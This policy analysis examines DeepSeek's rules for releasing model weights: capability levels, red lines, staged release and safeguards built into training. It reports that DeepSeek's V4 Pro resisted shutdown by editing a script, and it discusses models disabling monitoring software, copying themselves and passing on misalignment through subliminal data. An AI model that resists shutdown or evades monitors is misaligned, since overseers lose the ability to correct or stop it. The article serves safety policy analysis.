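| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse red lines, apply strict protections, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
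| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

A red line is a degree of danger that DeepSeek says its models must stay below. At L2, the company should also prefer protections that still work after publication, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), a report for the technology outlet Zhidongxi. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable at any level, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

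The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee can also invite outside experts. Because it doesn't have to, employees alone could approve a release that would make their employer money. DeepSeek does promise to keep the people who test models separate from those who manage releases.

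The policy relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek has followed it. DeepSeek has promised that the description accompanying each model will summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for publishing. This would be an improvement on V4 Pro, whose outside assessment came out more than three months after its weights. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins.

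### What DeepSeek promises after publication

After a release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about the model and accept reports of problems through a public contact. If its safety measurements are worse than expected, it will look for the cause and adjust its training data, training methods or detection systems, according to 观察者网. The ethics committee will receive reports of serious incidents.

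These steps could improve DeepSeek's hosted service and its next model, but they would not change copies on other people's computers. The measures 程 describes include no way to recall a faulty model and no promise to warn people who have downloaded it or send them a corrected one.

DeepSeek also says its licences and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy. The MIT licence, which it uses for most of its weights, places no limits on how people use a model. Stricter terms might give DeepSeek a legal claim against someone who used a model for an attack, but they would be little help if a model misbehaved while its owner was using it as intended.

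DeepSeek could, at little expense, keep a mailing list for companies that run its models and promise to publish corrected weights within a fixed time after confirming a serious fault. Neither measure would amount to a recall, but both would help users who want to update.

### When a rival's release lowers the level

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a model's level can change without any change to the model. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on tests of some dangerous ability and the best closed model scores 80. An unreleased DeepSeek model that scores 77 is L2. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 78, DeepSeek's model is weaker than the best open one, so it drops to L1 and can go online without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

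The open-weight score in this comparison can only go up, because nobody can recall the strongest published model, but the closed score can fall if a provider withdraws its model. For example, if the provider of the closed model that scores 80 withdrew it and the next-best closed model scored 76, DeepSeek's model would move from L2 to L3, assuming that DeepSeek stopped counting the withdrawn model.

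There is a good argument for comparing models this way. An attacker who can already download a model that scores 78 gains little from one that scores 77, so publishing DeepSeek's model now adds less risk. A fixed limit might drive users away from DeepSeek without making anyone safer. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copies were weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, which contributed to the decision to publish.

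One problem is that small improvements add up. If five companies in turn each publish a model four points better than the last, the best open score rises from 60 to 80, even though no single release adds much. To address this, DeepSeek's policy requires the company to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, but DeepSeek cannot control what other companies publish.

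The argument from marginal risk is much weaker for misalignment, because a company that installs DeepSeek's model gets that model's faults, whatever else is available. Suppose DeepSeek's model and the old open model that scores 60 both disable monitoring software in 30 percent of tests, while the competitor's new model does so in 5 percent. Before the competitor's release, a company that chose DeepSeek's model over the old one was no more likely to have this problem. After the release, a company that chooses DeepSeek's model over the competitor's is far more likely to have it. The release therefore increases the marginal risk from misalignment, but it also reduces the review required under DeepSeek's policy.

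With different numbers, the competitor's model could be the worse one. But the level would fall either way, because it depends on how capable the models are.

If the policy had been in force in August, V4 Pro would probably have been rated L1 throughout, despite how often it resisted shutdown, because its dangerous abilities trailed those of the best open models. DeepSeek would still have had to complete its ordinary safety assessment, which covers tendencies as well as abilities, and might have decided to wait. But the policy would not have required the committee to look at the shutdown results.

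Capability matters for misalignment because a weak model that resists shutdown can do less damage than a strong one. DeepSeek could keep its levels and add a rule for loss of control that does not depend on competitors. For example, the committee might review any model that, when tested without guardrails, disables monitoring or shutdown software in more than 5 percent of tests despite clear instructions not to. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would not change when another company published a model. State registration is not a substitute for such a rule, because it requires no evidence about how a model behaves.

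### Red lines and other Chinese commitments

DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is a separate document. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* has five kinds of red line across the four risk areas. 观察者网 reports that each depends on where a model operates, where the threat comes from and which abilities make the harm possible. For loss of control, a dangerous combination might be access to the servers the model runs on, a tendency to avoid shutdown and the ability to copy itself to other machines.

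These red lines do not change when a competitor releases a model. The framework's first version, from 2025, also sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers could deploy green models normally, needed stronger controls for yellow ones and had to suspend development or deployment of red ones. DeepSeek compares its model with other models before applying this more absolute test, so an L1 model may never get a red-line analysis. For loss of control, it would make more sense to do that analysis for every model.

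Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and also assessed V4 Pro for a fee. Perhaps few organisations in China have the necessary expertise, but DeepSeek would benefit from having other groups check the red lines too. Fangcun AI, which tested V4.1 Flash without funding from DeepSeek, would be one candidate.

Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer, according to 观察者网. This mainly addresses misuse, but a misaligned model that is worse at hacking would probably also do less damage.

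Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments in areas such as safety testing and transparency. DeepSeek's new policy is more specific about when the company will withhold weights.

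All these commitments are voluntary. Liu doubts that companies will always follow such rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy will be tested when the company has an L3 model that its competitors are about to match.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can publish it in stages, first offering it only as a hosted service, then giving the weights to selected organisations, and finally letting everyone download them. DeepSeek has promised only to consider this for L2 models.

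Hosted use can reveal rare faults, and faults that a model shows only outside tests, while DeepSeek can still change or withdraw it.

How much a delay reveals depends on how common the fault is and how often the developer notices it. Suppose that customers give the model 50 million tasks a week, and that DeepSeek recognises one in every 100 occurrences of a fault. If occurrences are independent, the chance that it recognises at least one is about

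1 − e^(−50,000,000 × fault rate × 0.01 × weeks)

The shortest of the three delays in the table is the 11 days Moonshot planned between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights.

| How often the fault appears | 11 days | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million tasks | 54% | 86% | 99.8% |
| Once in 10 million tasks | 8% | 18% | 45% |
| Once in 100 million tasks | 1% | 2% | 6% |

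Under these assumptions, DeepSeek would find most faults that appear once in a million tasks within a month, but few of the rarest ones even after three months. Better monitoring can shorten the wait. If DeepSeek recognised two in every 100 occurrences, it would learn as much in two weeks as it otherwise would in four.

Hosting would not reveal every kind of fault. Guardrails may hide some bad behaviour by blocking it, so DeepSeek would have to check what they had blocked. DeepSeek also could not see how the model behaves after other people fine-tune it. A fault that appears only on a certain date would stay hidden if that date came after the weights went public.

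Giving the weights to selected organisations would help with guardrails and fine-tuning. A hospital, a cloud company and a university could each run the model with their own tools and adapt it to their own work. Their contracts could require them to report faults, install corrections and delete the weights if DeepSeek asked. Since DeepSeek would know who had every copy, it could recall the model fairly reliably unless somebody leaked the weights.

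Leaks are a serious possibility, as Meta found when its first LLaMA model escaped from the researchers it had approved. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights in any month. Over three months, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^(3 × number of organisations)

That comes to about 6 percent for 20 organisations and 45 percent for 200. A small group is safer, but a larger one would use the model in more ways and find more faults.

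Staged release dates from at least 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest. OpenAI let outside researchers study the larger versions before publication, and released the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 could only write text. Smaller versions of a modern model that can operate a computer may not show the faults of the largest, so it would be better to release a single model in stages than to release its smaller versions first.

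Delaying publication of the weights makes hospitals that cannot send patients' records to an outside server wait to use the model, and most independent researchers wait to study its internal activity. Until then, DeepSeek would also have to serve all the model's users on its own scarce chips. If a competitor published first, some users might switch to its model permanently.

Waiting could even reduce the review a model gets under DeepSeek's current policy. If a competitor published a stronger model during the delay, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, and the company would no longer have to consider a staged release. DeepSeek could prevent this by allowing a model's level to rise but not fall after its first assessment.

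A delay is useful only if the company is willing to cancel the release. Canceling gets harder once a hosted model is popular and customers expect the weights by a certain date. DeepSeek could decide beforehand which findings would stop publication, so that the committee would not have to set a standard under pressure from users.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Developers can also build protections into the model. The simplest is to train it to refuse dangerous requests. The downloaded model keeps this behavior, but people can remove it with a little further training. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous may still contain the explanation.

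In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then checked the flagged ones with a classifier. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

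The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on related text, but the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which developers apply to a finished model, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. In the study's own comparisons, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as those methods.

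300 million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 long books, and an attacker would have to collect that much text on a specialised subject. But it is only about 0.05% of the text the models were first trained on, and a government or a rich company could afford to train a model on far more.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A model with a search tool could therefore look up and use some of the information that had been filtered out of its training data.

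It is also uncertain how well the method would work on the strongest Chinese models. Kimi K2 has about 145 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and Moonshot trained it on about 28 times as much text. If a filter missed the same share of dangerous documents, K2 would be trained on about 28 times as many of them. A larger model might also be better at working out missing facts from related ones.

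Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that depends less on finding every dangerous document. During training, they directed what the model learned about the unwanted subject into a particular set of weights, then erased those weights at the end. In one experiment, they removed knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after an existing method that removes knowledge from a finished model. With this approach, a company could keep the complete model for its hosted service and publish the version with the knowledge erased.

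Both methods require the developer to choose the unwanted subjects before training. If DeepSeek discovered a dangerous ability just before release, it could not apply either one without the expense of retraining the model. According to 程, DeepSeek says it strictly cleans and filters its training text. It is unclear whether it removes whole areas of dangerous knowledge, as in *Deep Ignorance*, or mainly illegal and low-quality text.

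Removing hacking ability, as Alibaba and Tencent plan to do, is probably harder than removing knowledge of pathogens. Programmers need to understand security flaws to avoid them, so a model that knew nothing about them might write worse code. It would also be less useful to people who defend networks.

### Knowledge and disposition

A developer can try to remove the specialised facts needed to make a biological weapon, but resisting shutdown takes very little special knowledge. V4 Pro needed to be able to interpret a script and edit a file, and any good programming model must be able to do both. Removing these skills would ruin the model for ordinary work. Even a model trained on no text about shutdown might infer that it cannot finish a task after someone switches it off.

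Training data can still influence a model's disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave, then gave them questions with a choice between aligned and misaligned actions. Adding many synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, while adding documents about misbehaving AI increased them. The effects shrank but persisted after the later training that turns the models into assistants.

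The largest improvement in that study came from adding good examples, which suggests that filtering is only part of the solution. The study measured models' answers to written questions, and a model that answers correctly may behave differently when it has to choose between obeying a shutdown notice and finishing a task on a real computer.

A filter can also miss data that causes a bad disposition. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another experiment, a misaligned model passed on some of its misalignment the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when the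 two models started from different weights. That limits the danger, but developers often train a model on answers from an earlier version of itself, and a search of those answers for harmful content might find nothing wrong.

Later in training, developers reward models for completing long tasks, which could teach a model to work around anything that interrupts it, including a shutdown script. Removing documents from the earlier training data would not change those rewards. Developers could address the problem more directly by including shutdowns in some practice tasks and rewarding the model for accepting them, even when it has not finished.

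Unlike a safeguard against misuse, a safeguard against misalignment doesn't usually need to survive a determined attack, because a user such as a hospital has no reason to make its model resist shutdown. It does need to survive ordinary fine-tuning, for example on medical records or customer conversations, so DeepSeek would have to test fine-tuned copies too.
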